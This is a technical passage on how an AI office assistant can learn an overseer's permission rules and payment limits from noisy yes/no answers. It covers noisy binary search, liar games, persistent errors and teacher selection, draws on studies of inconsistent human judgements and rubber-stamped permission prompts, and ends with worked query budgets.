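The rules must form an ordered scale, as payment limits do, and be equally likely at the start. Errors must be independent and occur at the same known rate, below one half, for every question.

No method can do much better. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives a lower bound that works out to about 65 questions on average in this example. The bound is below 72 partly because the system may fail 5% of the time. The system could give an arbitrary answer without asking any questions in one search out of 20, which would save 5% of the questions on average.

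Gu and Xu find the exact growth rate. When N is large, the best possible average approaches

(1 − δ) × log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The first part is the number of questions needed to find the limit, about 68 here. The second, about 7, is roughly the number needed to settle two comparisons reliably, one on each side of the limit.

A bound on the average number of questions still allows some very long searches. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) prove that the actual number is bounded by the benchmark plus lower-order terms. They also found a flaw in an earlier, widely used proof, which selected answers by the position of the question and treated them as independent, although each position depends on earlier answers.

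Their results also show that the system needs fewer questions if it knows which limits are common. The number of bits to find is then the entropy of the starting probabilities instead of log₂ N. If there is a 90% chance that the overseer's limit is one of the ten round hundreds from 100 to 1,000 pounds, the 101 possible limits have an entropy of 4.1 bits instead of 6.7. At an error rate of 0.2, this lowers the benchmark from 24 questions to 15.

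Nowak extends reweighting to classes without an order, under three conditions. The error rate must be below one half, the system must use a value above the true rate in step 3, and the class must be "1-neighborly". This last condition means that any two questions are connected by a chain of questions in which only one rule changes its label at each step. Payment limits meet the condition, because a limit of 380 pounds is the only one that labels payments of 380 and 390 differently. The guarantee for 2²⁰ such limits is 337 questions, which is loose but grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

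Secret lists do not meet the condition, because half of them give different labels to an action with no attributes and an action with one. Nowak's theorem therefore does not apply to the class of lists over 20 attributes, which also contains 2²⁰ rules, and the benchmark of 72 may be unachievable. If all 20 attributes are on the list, only a question about an attribute by itself can confirm that it is on the list, because the overseer would forbid any action with two or more attributes even if that one were not listed. The system must therefore check each of the 20 attributes separately, and a reasonable plan is to repeat each question until one answer leads, which takes about 167 questions in total.

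The benchmark is even less informative when exactly one of 1,024 kinds is forbidden. At an error rate of 0.2, it gives 36 questions, but even an honest overseer may have to answer 1,023. A weaker version of Nowak's condition, for answers without errors, lets up to k rules change at each step. But *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives examples in which k grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rules, so the resulting bound is very loose.

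Reweighting never deletes a rule, so the system also loses the warning that an empty version space gives (Section 2). It can then treat conflicting answers as the overseer's mistakes when its class of rules is wrong. Nowak's safeguard divides the questions into three equal parts. The system uses the first for reweighting and the second for randomly drawn actions, and picks a rule from each. It uses the third for actions that the two rules label differently, and keeps the rule that makes fewer mistakes on them. With n questions in total, the final rule's expected error rate is at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two, which is ten percentage points for 300 questions.

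### A limited number of wrong answers

The system can identify the target with certainty if the overseer makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, but not if every answer has some chance of being wrong. Mathematicians study the case with a limit on mistakes as the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of a number and the other has to find it by asking yes/no questions. According to Pelc, Alfréd Rényi described a version with random errors in 1961. Stanisław Ulam independently asked in 1976 how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the other player may lie once or twice.

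Without lies the answer is 20. With at most one lie it is 25, as Pelc proved in 1987. To see why fewer are not enough, count the possible stories. In a game of q questions, the player either never lies or lies in one of the q answers, which makes q + 1 stories for each number. Two different numbers must never lead to the same series of answers, and there are only 2^q series, so for N numbers

N × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

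For a million numbers, it takes at least 25 questions to pass this test. With two lies, each number has 1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 stories, which raises the minimum to 29, and 29 questions are enough.

*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) shows how to find the number in 25 questions. The questioner first asks for its 20 binary digits. One candidate then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The next question asks whether the number is in a group made up of the candidate that fits every answer and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, ten candidates remain, and the other player has already lied whichever of them is right. The remaining answers must therefore be honest, and four are enough to find the number. If the answer is yes, the first candidate and the 11 others remain, and the questioner splits them in a similar way. Asking every question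 twice, and a third time if the two answers differ, would take up to 41 questions.

This saving depends on being free to ask about any group of numbers. An overseer answering membership queries about payments can say whether the limit is at least 500 pounds, but no single payment tests whether the limit is one of 12 scattered amounts. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) describes a strategy that tolerates one lie and uses only "is it less than this?" questions. For a million numbers, it guarantees an answer in about 35 questions, compared with 25 when any group is allowed. Slightly less restricted questions can close such gaps. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) proves that with three lies, questions about at most four ranges of numbers can replace arbitrary ones whenever arbitrary ones reach the theoretical minimum.

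The restriction adds the most questions when each question can cover only a few cases. If the overseer forbids emailing one client out of 200 and may answer wrongly once, the system needs two approvals to clear a client. Asking about one client at a time can therefore take at least 398 questions. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) covers the general case, in which a question may name up to k items. With up to ℓ wrong answers, its upper and lower bounds on the number of questions differ by at most 2ℓ + 1.

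A fixed limit on mistakes suits a careful overseer better than a careless one. An overseer with an error rate of 0.2 has less than a 3% chance of making at most one mistake in 25 answers.

### Errors that grow near the limit

People usually make more mistakes about amounts close to their limit. An overseer with a limit of 380 pounds will seldom approve 900 by accident but may well waver over 390. Bisection closes in on the limit quickly, so most of its questions are about amounts near it, where the answers are least reliable.

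In a simple model of this, the overseer answers correctly with probability 1/2 + d/1,000 when a payment is d pounds from the limit, up to a distance of 300 pounds. The error rate is therefore 0.49 at 10 pounds, 0.4 at 100 pounds, and 0.2 at 300 pounds or more.

To find the limit to within 10 pounds, the system has to be able to tell a limit of 370 from a limit of 390. Whatever payment it asks about, the chance of a yes differs by at most 0.02 between the two cases. Over n answers, the expected number of yeses differs by at most 0.02n, while chance alone typically shifts the total by about √n/2. For a 5% risk of confusing the two limits, the difference has to be about 3.3 times as large as this random variation:

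0.02n = 3.3 × √n/2, which gives n ≈ 6,800.

On a scale of 1,000 pounds, finding the limit to within 10 pounds means an accuracy of ε = 0.01. For any ε, the same calculation gives

n ≈ 0.68/ε².

| Accuracy | Benchmark if the error rate is 0.2 everywhere | Answers needed if errors grow near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| within 100 pounds | 8 | 68 |
| within 10 pounds | 20 | 6,800 |
| within 1 pound | 32 | 680,000 |

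The middle column grows with log(1/ε) and the last with 1/ε². The last column covers only the final step of telling two limits apart, but the earlier steps add relatively few queries. Each time the system halves ε, the number of queries quadruples, so the last halving takes about three times as many as all the previous ones together. The 1/ε² growth does not depend on asking close to the limit. Questions about payments further from the limit get more reliable answers, but the error rate never falls below 0.2, so random errors still obscure the small difference the system is looking for.

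Karp and Kleinberg introduced a general version of this problem in 2007. In their model, the chance of each answer may change in any way along the scale, as long as it never reverses direction. The system only has to find a point where that chance is within ε of a chosen level, such as 50%. For N points, the number of questions grows in proportion to (log N)/ε², and Karp and Kleinberg proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

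Constant factors matter a great deal here. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two methods would need fewer questions than plain repetition only when the number of points has about a hundred billion digits. Their own method needs fewer questions than repetition from about 1,000 points in tests with ε = 0.1, and 2.3 times fewer for a billion points. For 101 payment limits and an accuracy of 100 pounds, the main term of their method's bound is about 230 questions.

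An assistant may not need the exact limit. If the overseer can hardly tell 380 pounds from 390, misplacing the limit slightly probably does little harm. The assistant can also aim for a more cautious limit, such as the amount the overseer approves 70% of the time, which is 180 pounds in this model. The overseer then decides the doubtful payments individually.

### Errors that come back unchanged

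Repetition and reweighting both assume that errors in repeated answers to the same question are independent, but some errors are persistent. An overseer who wrongly believes that the firm can recall any email will give the same wrong answer each time, so asking again gives no new information.

The system can only compare answers about different actions. To learn whether personal data is on a secret list, it could ask about five different actions that use personal data and have no other attribute that might be on the list. If the overseer misjudges each action independently with probability 0.2, the majority answer is wrong about 6% of the time. This works because every rule in the class gives all five actions the same label. In the class of all possible rules, an answer about one kind of action gives no information about any other, so the system cannot detect a persistent error.

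*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) studies a harsher model. An adversary chooses up to ℓ cases and gives the same wrong answer every time the system makes a membership query about one of them. Answers to equivalence queries are still correct, so when the overseer rejects a proposed rule, the counterexample is genuine. The system therefore relies on counterexamples over membership answers when they conflict.

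In the payroll example from Section 4, the overseer forbids sending personal data outside the firm and nothing else, and names the payroll email when the system proposes that nothing is forbidden. Suppose the overseer then wrongly says that using personal data inside the firm is also forbidden. The system proposes a ban on all use of personal data, which the overseer rejects because the assistant is allowed to pay a colleague's salary.

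That counterexample corrects the mistake, because if the assistant may use personal data and spend money in one action, it may also take an action that only uses personal data. The system drops the ban and again proposes that nothing is forbidden, and the overseer again objects to the payroll email. This time the system finds the right pair of attributes. One wrong answer has raised the number of proposals from two to four.

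For rules in which added risk never makes an action allowed, the proof by Angluin and colleagues limits how many extra proposals wrong answers can cause. With n attributes, each wrong "forbidden" adds at most two proposals, and each wrong "allowed" adds at most n. A wrong "allowed" is worse because it can hide a small forbidden combination, and the system may then discover up to n larger ones in its place. If the target has m smallest forbidden combinations, n is at least 2 and ℓ answers are wrong, the total is at most m + nℓ + 1 proposals. For ten attributes, one smallest forbidden combination and five wrong answers, the limit is 52 proposals, compared with 2 if every answer is correct. Each objection that adds a prohibition can also require up to 55 membership queries.

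Finite automata (Section 4) and decision trees also remain learnable in this model, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the rule and the amount of error. This is because both can include a few arbitrary exceptions without getting much larger. But Angluin and colleagues construct a class for which the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of wrong answers.

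Learning takes far fewer queries when an unsure overseer admits it. Angluin and colleagues also consider overseers who say "I don't know" in up to ℓ cases but never answer wrongly. If the final rule may label those cases either way, the system needs at most m + 1 proposals and n × (m + ℓ) membership queries. In the example with five difficult cases, the limits are 2 proposals and 60 membership queries. A cautious assistant can treat the undecided cases as forbidden until somebody decides them.

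The weak point of both models is that they rely on correct answers to equivalence queries, although people often misjudge whole rules (Section 4). An overseer with a fixed misunderstanding may also give counterexamples that reflect it, and the system then learns the misunderstanding as if it were the target. Correcting it takes information from another source, such as a colleague who knows that the firm cannot recall emails.

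### Choosing whom to ask

An office often has several people who could answer a query, and some make fewer mistakes than others. An answer with an error rate of 0.06 carries at most 0.67 bits, compared with 0.28 bits at a rate of 0.2. By this measure, the more accurate person is the better choice if their answers cost less than 2.4 times as much. The comparison assumes that people's errors are independent, because asking a second person doesn't help if both share the same misunderstanding.

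Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study a system that can choose among several teachers. The teachers agree on how good each item is, but differ in accuracy and cost. A question asks which of two items is better, and the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in value and β measures the teacher's reliability. Close comparisons are therefore harder, and a teacher with β = 0 answers at random.

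Freedman and colleagues give two bounds on the number of questions. Both use the worst-case accuracy a, which is the accuracy of the least reliable teacher on the closest comparison. The first is meant as an upper limit on the number of questions needed to learn the values with confidence κ, if that takes r right answers:

r(1 − a) / (aκ).

The second is meant as a lower limit on the number needed to get at least one right answer about every pair of N items:

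log(κ/a) × N(N − 1) / (2 log(1 − a)).

Neither formula works as printed, because both results fall as the required confidence rises. For r = 100, a = 0.8 and κ = 0.95, the first gives 26 questions, too few for 100 right answers, because it uses r(1 − a)/a, the expected number of wrong answers before the r-th right one, instead of the expected total. Collecting 100 right answers takes 125 questions on average, and about 135 for 95% confidence. The second formula gives a negative number for the same accuracy and confidence. The correct formula for a single pair is log(1 − κ)/log(1 − a), which rounds up to two questions here.

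Even a corrected count of right answers helps only if the system can recognise them, so Freedman and colleagues require an accuracy above one half. Right answers then outnumber wrong ones in the long run, and the system can identify them by majority. At exactly one half, the answers carry no information, and the benchmark becomes infinite. If the system knew that an overseer was wrong 80% of the time, it could reverse every answer and learn as much as it would from one who is right 80% of the time. It can't tell whether to reverse the answers if it doesn't know whether the overseer's accuracy is above or below one half.

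Freedman and colleagues say the condition holds if at least one teacher has β above zero and at least one pair of items differs in value. But the bounds use the minimum over all teachers, so a single teacher who answers at random lowers a to one half. The example in their paper includes such a teacher, so the system has to exclude such teachers before applying any bound of this kind.

A less reliable teacher is sometimes more informative than a more reliable one. A teacher who always prefers the better item reveals the order of the items but not how far apart they are. A less reliable teacher makes fewer mistakes as the difference grows, so the system can estimate the difference from how often the mistakes occur. This helps when the system has to weigh values against each other. The size of the difference is irrelevant to a yes/no permission, so the more accurate teacher is normally the better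 one to ask in that case.

In simulations, a system recommending conferences to a student earned more when it chose which teacher to ask each question than when teachers were picked at random. With random picks, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

The system can estimate how reliable people are relative to each other by asking all of them about the same pair several times. Measuring an actual error rate requires questions with known answers. Estimating a rate of 0.2 to within five percentage points takes about 250 of them, more than twice the 95 questions that reweighting needs to find one payment limit among a million. Nowak's version needs only a rough estimate that is safely above the true rate and below one half.

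## How human overseers answer in practice

The error rates in Section 8 were assumptions. Researchers have measured real ones by asking the same person the same question twice and by planting actions that a careful person would refuse. People who judge the same hard case twice often contradict themselves, and people who review an AI agent's actions all day approve most of the dangerous ones.

### Asking the same person twice

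Much of the evidence on repeated questions comes from choices about kidney transplants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

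When respondents saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Answers were much less stable in the hardest pairs, where four features favoured each patient.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had found the same pattern in two smaller groups, of 19 and 52 people, over up to ten sessions. In the larger group, people departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on pairs of patients that almost everyone judged alike, and 12% to 14% of the time on contested pairs. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that answers were less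 stable when these weights gave the two patients closer total scores.

These results fit the model in Section 8, in which errors become more common near the limit, and contradict a single error rate for all questions. They also suggest that most of the changes are not slips of the finger. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People also seem to have hesitated over the contested pairs, where unusual answers took longer than usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1.

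This measure of instability understates how random the answers are, because the "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often. On average, someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer only 34% of the time, although half of their answers would be wrong.

A simpler measure is how often people give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies from an AI model and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A 32% rate of disagreement therefore gives p = 0.2, the rate used for most of the examples in Section 8. Agreement was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, which gives error rates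 of about 0.15 and 0.29. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the same direction as in the kidney studies.

None of these experiments can detect persistent errors, because a person who makes them looks perfectly stable.

### When the rule itself moves

Some answers may change because people change their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The drift was concentrated in some people. The study compared 153 participants whose answers and models were both less stable than the median with 147 who were stable on both counts. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. In three of the four tests, predictions for that group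 also got worse as people answered more questions after the model was trained.

Exact identification assumes that a single rule produced all the answers, so the task is no longer well defined if the overseer's rule drifts during questioning. Suppose an overseer's payment limit is 600 pounds when the system begins its bisection. They approve a payment of 500 pounds, then lower their limit to 300 after a bad sales report. The system now asks only about payments above 500 pounds, and the overseer refuses every one. It concludes that the limit is 500 pounds, which the overseer has never held. Although every answer was truthful and the version space contains exactly one rule, the system will now make payments of 400 pounds that the overseer forbids.

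Reweighting can recover from this because it treats the early approval as a possible mistake. But the new answers have to outweigh the old ones, so the more the system has learned about the old rule, the longer it takes to learn the new one.

Repeating old questions does not settle whether the overseer's rule has changed. With an error rate of 0.1, two answers to the same question differ 18% of the time. A system that repeats ten old questions should therefore expect about two changed answers even if the rule is the same.

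The right response to a changed answer also depends on why it changed. If the answers vary at random around a fixed rule, the system should pool them all, but if the overseer has changed their mind, it should discard the old ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which has happened. Many of their more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They might have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they thought, which would make the later ones better. Asking people to explain a changed answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

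General principles seem to last longer than judgements about particular cases. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread their own statements from about 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still represented their preferences. Endorsing an old statement is easier than reproducing it, so this figure is not comparable with the retest results. Still, an overseer can firmly support the rule "be careful with client data" but change their mind from one week to the next about whether a particular email breaks it.

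An overseer may also have no rule for the queries to uncover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticises training AI models on human ratings, on the grounds that people answer questions they have no opinion on and construct a judgement from whatever the question brings to mind. An overseer who has never thought about whether the assistant may reply to job applicants will still say yes or no. The kidney choices were probably more prone to this problem than office permissions would be, because few participants can have made such choices before.

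### Approving out of habit

Permission prompts produce a different kind of error, in which people approve dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure is not an error rate. To measure how often people miss a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

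Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The two groups also differ. The 97% comes from customers working on their own projects, who have something to lose. The testers may have been less careful because the test environment contained nothing of theirs, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

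Other studies have found the same habit, though not to the same extent. Of the practitioners that Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully. Respondents probably overstated how careful they are. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or obtain higher privileges. If they do, the error rate is lower for requests that look risky.

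Dangerous requests do not always look risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. A request to run a Python set-up script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Missing a danger that the prompt does not show is a persistent error. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not provide an error rate.

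People without a software background did better than Anthropic's testers when they had fewer, clearer requests to judge. Yan asked 34 such people to approve or refuse each of an assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day, all described in plain language. They refused 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and allowed 94.1% of the actions the day's tasks required. Each decision took about eight seconds.

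Yan's results also show that people do not necessarily review prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Participants who had set standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred to them, compared with 40.3% for participants who judged every action. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. Participants who had set rules may also have felt that the rules already protected them.

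The form of the question also seems to matter. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Because replies to individual requests are almost always yes, each carries at most 0.19 bits of information, compared with at most 0.96 bits for a reply to a plan. Users probably read plans more closely, but they also have more reasons to reject them, many of which have nothing to do with permission.

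### What one answer is worth

These refusal rates make it possible to estimate how much an overseer's answer tells the system. Let s be the share of safe actions that people refuse and d the share of dangerous ones. If both kinds of action are equally likely, the information in one answer is

H((s + d)/2) − (H(s) + H(d))/2,

where H is the binary entropy from Section 8. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second is the part of that unpredictability that would remain if the system already knew whether the action was safe, so it is noise.

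Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused safe commands. Assume that they did so 3% of the time, the rate at which customers refuse requests of all kinds. Early in a session, with d = 0.17, one answer then carries

0.469 − (0.194 + 0.658)/2 = 0.043 bits.

After 50 prompts, with d = 0.05, each of the testers' answers carries 0.002 bits. An honest overseer can give at most one bit per answer. Getting one bit from the testers takes about 23 answers early on and about 530 later. At ten seconds per answer, that is about four minutes early on and nearly an hour and a half later.

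The same formula works for Yan's participants and for a study of phone permissions. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users about requests from well-known apps. In six of the situations, the user had just tried to do something that needed the permission, such as taking a picture, which needs camera access. People refused 8% of these requests. In six others, there was no good reason for the request, and people refused only 55%.

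| Who answered | Safe actions refused | Actions to refuse that they refused | Bits per answer | Answers per bit | Share of approved actions that they should have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early | 3% (assumed) | 17% | 0.043 | 23 | 46% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 3% (assumed) | 5% | 0.002 | 530 | 49.5% |
| Yan's participants, judging every action | 6% | 60% | 0.26 | 4 | 30% |
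| Groschupp and colleagues' phone users | 8% | 55% | 0.20 | 5 | 33% |

The last column again assumes that half of all requests deserve a refusal, so a system that learned nothing from an approval would put the chance that the request deserved a refusal at 50%. A tired tester's approval barely changes that figure. A refusal is more informative. Early in a session, 85% of the commands that testers refused would be dangerous.

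The rows are not strictly comparable, because each study used a different standard for what people should refuse. In Yan's study, buying $12 of travel insurance counts as overreach, but some participants may have wanted it. If so, they were right to approve it, and the table counts their correct answers as mistakes. Anthropic's planted commands don't have this problem, because nobody could have wanted them.

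With a symmetric error rate of 0.2, an answer carries 0.28 bits. Answers from Yan's participants and the phone users carry close to that much, so the question counts in Section 8 for that error rate are a reasonable guide for people who judge a modest number of requests in plain language. Those counts are far too low for someone clicking through commands. At 23 answers per bit, the first 50 prompts of a session yield about two bits, half of the four needed to identify one secret list out of 16.

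Real requests are also rarely split evenly between dangerous and safe. If only one in 100 is dangerous, even an early answer carries about 0.002 bits of information on average.

Repeating the question and taking the majority answer, the usual remedy for random errors, also fails here. Anthropic's testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so a majority vote would approve nearly every one. The system would have to count refusals instead. If fresh testers' answers were independent, it could ask 44 times about each action and treat the action as forbidden after four or more refusals, with an error rate below 5% for both safe and dangerous actions. But testers would not stay fresh through 44 questions about every action, and at their later approval rates the same accuracy would take about 1,000 answers per action.

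Even that calculation may be too optimistic. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% could mean that every tester notices about one danger in six, or that one tester in six notices them all. In the second case, asking the same person again would not help, and the system would do better to find out who is paying attention. It could test a particular overseer with a few planted requests whose answers are known, though these would add to the number of questions.

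### Questions that suit the learner better than the person

Efficient methods select the cases whose answers are hardest to predict, and people often find those cases the hardest to judge. Lang and Baum had this problem in 1992, when they tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by asking people to label program-generated images. To find the boundary between a 5 and a 7, the program would show a blurred image halfway between the two. People could not label such images reliably, and the attempt failed.

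The office assistant's questions make sense to a human, but they also tend toward borderline cases. Bisection closes in on the limit (Section 8), and a search for forbidden combinations soon reaches actions that are barely acceptable. The kidney studies suggest that answers about such cases will be the least stable.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to test when choosing questions carefully is still worthwhile. Each simulated person usually scored patients by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. One method picked comparisons at random. A second picked the comparison that its current model scored closest to a tie. A third, Bayesian method tracked many possible models and picked the comparison expected to give the most information. The researchers then measured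 how many of 1,000 new comparisons each method predicted correctly.

With stable answers, both careful methods beat random questions. The advantage then depended on what went wrong:

| Problem | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| The person's weights change, 5 features | The Bayesian method usually regains its lead, often within 10 to 20 comparisons |
| The weights change after 20 or 30 comparisons, 10 features | Both careful methods are often no better, and sometimes worse |
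| The model leaves out much of what the person considers | Little or no advantage |
| Random error affects the comparison of the two scores | The Bayesian method keeps its lead, but the other loses it when errors are frequent |
| The weights themselves vary at random from one question to the next | Little or no advantage unless the variation is small |

Adaptive methods choose each question based on earlier answers. When those answers go out of date, the earlier questions have narrowed down a rule that no longer applies, while random questions at least cover the whole range. Keswani and colleagues expect adaptive methods to recover eventually, but this may take more than 50 comparisons, even though these methods are meant to reduce the number of questions.

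The last two rows of the table matter most for interpreting the human data. Under both kinds of noise, people contradict themselves more often in close comparisons, so the instability found in the kidney studies fits either. But careful questioning still helps under the first kind and gains almost nothing under the second. A designer who knows only that an overseer gives inconsistent answers to 15% of hard questions therefore cannot tell whether the efficient methods of the earlier sections will help. One simple precaution is to mix in some random questions and compare how well the answers to each set predict later answers.

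### Borrowing other people's answers

If one person's answers are scarce and unreliable, a system could start from what other people have said. This helps only to the extent that people agree. Groschupp and colleagues included 15 situations in which allowing or refusing was a matter of taste, and more than 75% of participants gave the same answer in only four of them. When people saw only the app's name and the permission, they agreed that much in 38 of 84 cases.

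Agreement also varies with the subject. In the survey behind *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 203 people imagined training a future assistant and decided which of their data it could share with which tools. About 98% gave the same answer about their music listening history, judging by the reported spread, but they split roughly 55 to 45 on account credentials. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the survey, adds that the same person will often share their location with one app and withhold it from another. A system therefore can't simply copy a typical user's settings, or apply one setting per user to a whole type of data.

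These survey answers served as test data for the program described in Section 2, which predicts a person's decisions from their own earlier ones and those of similar users. The test covered 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

| Earlier queries from the same person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| none | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

People allowed sharing in 69.3% of these decisions, so always predicting "allow" would have been slightly more accurate than the program in the first row, which was given the person's age, habits and attitudes but none of their decisions. Nearly all of the useful information came from the person's own answers. The table also understates the number of these answers, since a query such as booking a flight can involve decisions about several types of data.

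With the full history, a prediction reduces the uncertainty about a decision by at least 0.28 bits, about as much as one answer from an overseer with an error rate of 0.2. It requires no extra work from the overseer. But the program was scored only on firm decisions ("always share" or "never share"), which leaves out the cases people preferred to decide individually. Those are presumably harder to predict. The program also wrongly granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said "never".

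Groschupp and colleagues tested a method that requires even less from the user. Participants wrote a short statement of their attitude to privacy, and a language model then made decisions on their behalf. With the statement, GPT-4o matched 70.42% of individual decisions, up from 66.49% without it. A Mistral model improved from 67.40% to 69.93%. The effect varied widely between people, from a gain of 55 percentage points for one person to a loss of 33 for another. People with simple, strong views gained most, while some of those whose match fell had made decisions that contradicted their own statements.

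Adding eight of a person's own decisions to the statement did not improve the overall match between GPT-4o's decisions and theirs. It made GPT-4o more cautious, so the model granted fewer permissions the person would have refused but also refused more that they would have granted. By contrast, earlier answers produced a large gain in the data-sharing survey. That survey kept only people's firm decisions, which may explain part of the difference.

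A mismatch does not always mean that the model was wrong. When participants reviewed 611 cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them about allowing or refusing, they sided with the model 49% of the time. They accepted stricter decisions more readily than looser ones: 60% agreed when the model had refused something they had allowed, but only 27% when it had allowed something they had refused. However, participants had just read the model's explanation, and Groschupp and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether its reasons were good or only persuasive. The reversals are another sign that a person's first answer is an uncertain guide to what they want.

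Both teams found that the models' confidence helps to decide when to ask. The most confident predictions of the program for agent data were correct 94.4% of the time, but they covered only a quarter of the requests. Groschupp and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 100% for "allow" and 50% for "refuse". Their system then settled 64.3% of requests without granting anything the user had refused, but in 30% of those decisions it refused something the user had allowed.

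## A query budget worked from start to finish

Suppose the office assistant has ten risk attributes instead of four, and a payment limit between 0 and 1,000 pounds. Its designer wants to find the limit to the nearest 10 pounds, and assumes that the overseer has a secret list of forbidden attributes. If every answer is correct, the system needs ten questions for the list, each about an action with a single attribute, and seven bisection steps for the limit. The total is 17 questions, which take just under three minutes at ten seconds an answer.

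If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the system can ask every question seven times and take the majority answer. Each majority is then wrong about 0.3% of the time, and the chance of at least one mistake across the 17 questions is 4.5%, just under the allowed failure chance of δ = 0.05. Asking five times would leave a 14% chance. Asking seven times takes 119 answers, or 20 minutes. If the system instead stopped asking each question once one answer led by three, it would need about 64 answers on average. The Section 8 benchmark for 17 bits is 32 answers, but probably no method can reach it with secret lists.

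An overseer who sees the same question seven times in a row will probably repeat the first answer from memory. To avoid this, the system can shuffle the ten attribute questions and use a different example each time. It has to settle the limit questions in order, because the majority answer to each one determines the amount in the next.

### Checking costs more than learning

These answers don't test whether the overseer's rule is a secret list. If the overseer forbids only combinations of two or more risks, as in the example in Section 2, the assistant will be wrong about 1,013 of the 1,024 kinds of action.

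The remedy is an audit using the random checks from Section 4. With perfect answers, it requires checking 300 actions (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), which takes 50 minutes, compared with three minutes for learning the rule.

An overseer with an error rate of 0.1 misses a tenth of the flaws, which raises the number of actions to 333. They also wrongly object to about 33 correct labels. The system can ask again about each disputed action until one answer leads by four, counting the first objection. This takes about six more answers per mistaken objection, or 208 in total, and leaves a correct rule with less than a 5% chance of failing the audit.

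The audit therefore takes about 541 answers, more than four fifths of the total budget of 660. All 660 answers take an hour and 50 minutes.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Learning takes the larger share of the queries when the class of possible rules is wider. If the designer assumes only that added risk never makes a forbidden action allowed, learning a rule over the ten attributes takes up to 462 questions instead of ten. With no assumption about how the attributes combine, it takes 1,024. Longer questionnaires also need more repeats per question, because each added question is another chance for the majority answer to be wrong.

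| Class | Questions with perfect answers, including the limit | Repeats of each | Answers at an error rate of 0.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret list | 17 | 7 | 119 | 20 minutes |
| Added risk never makes an action allowed | 469 | 13 | 6,097 | 17 hours |
| Any rule at all | 1,031 | 15 | 15,465 | 43 hours |

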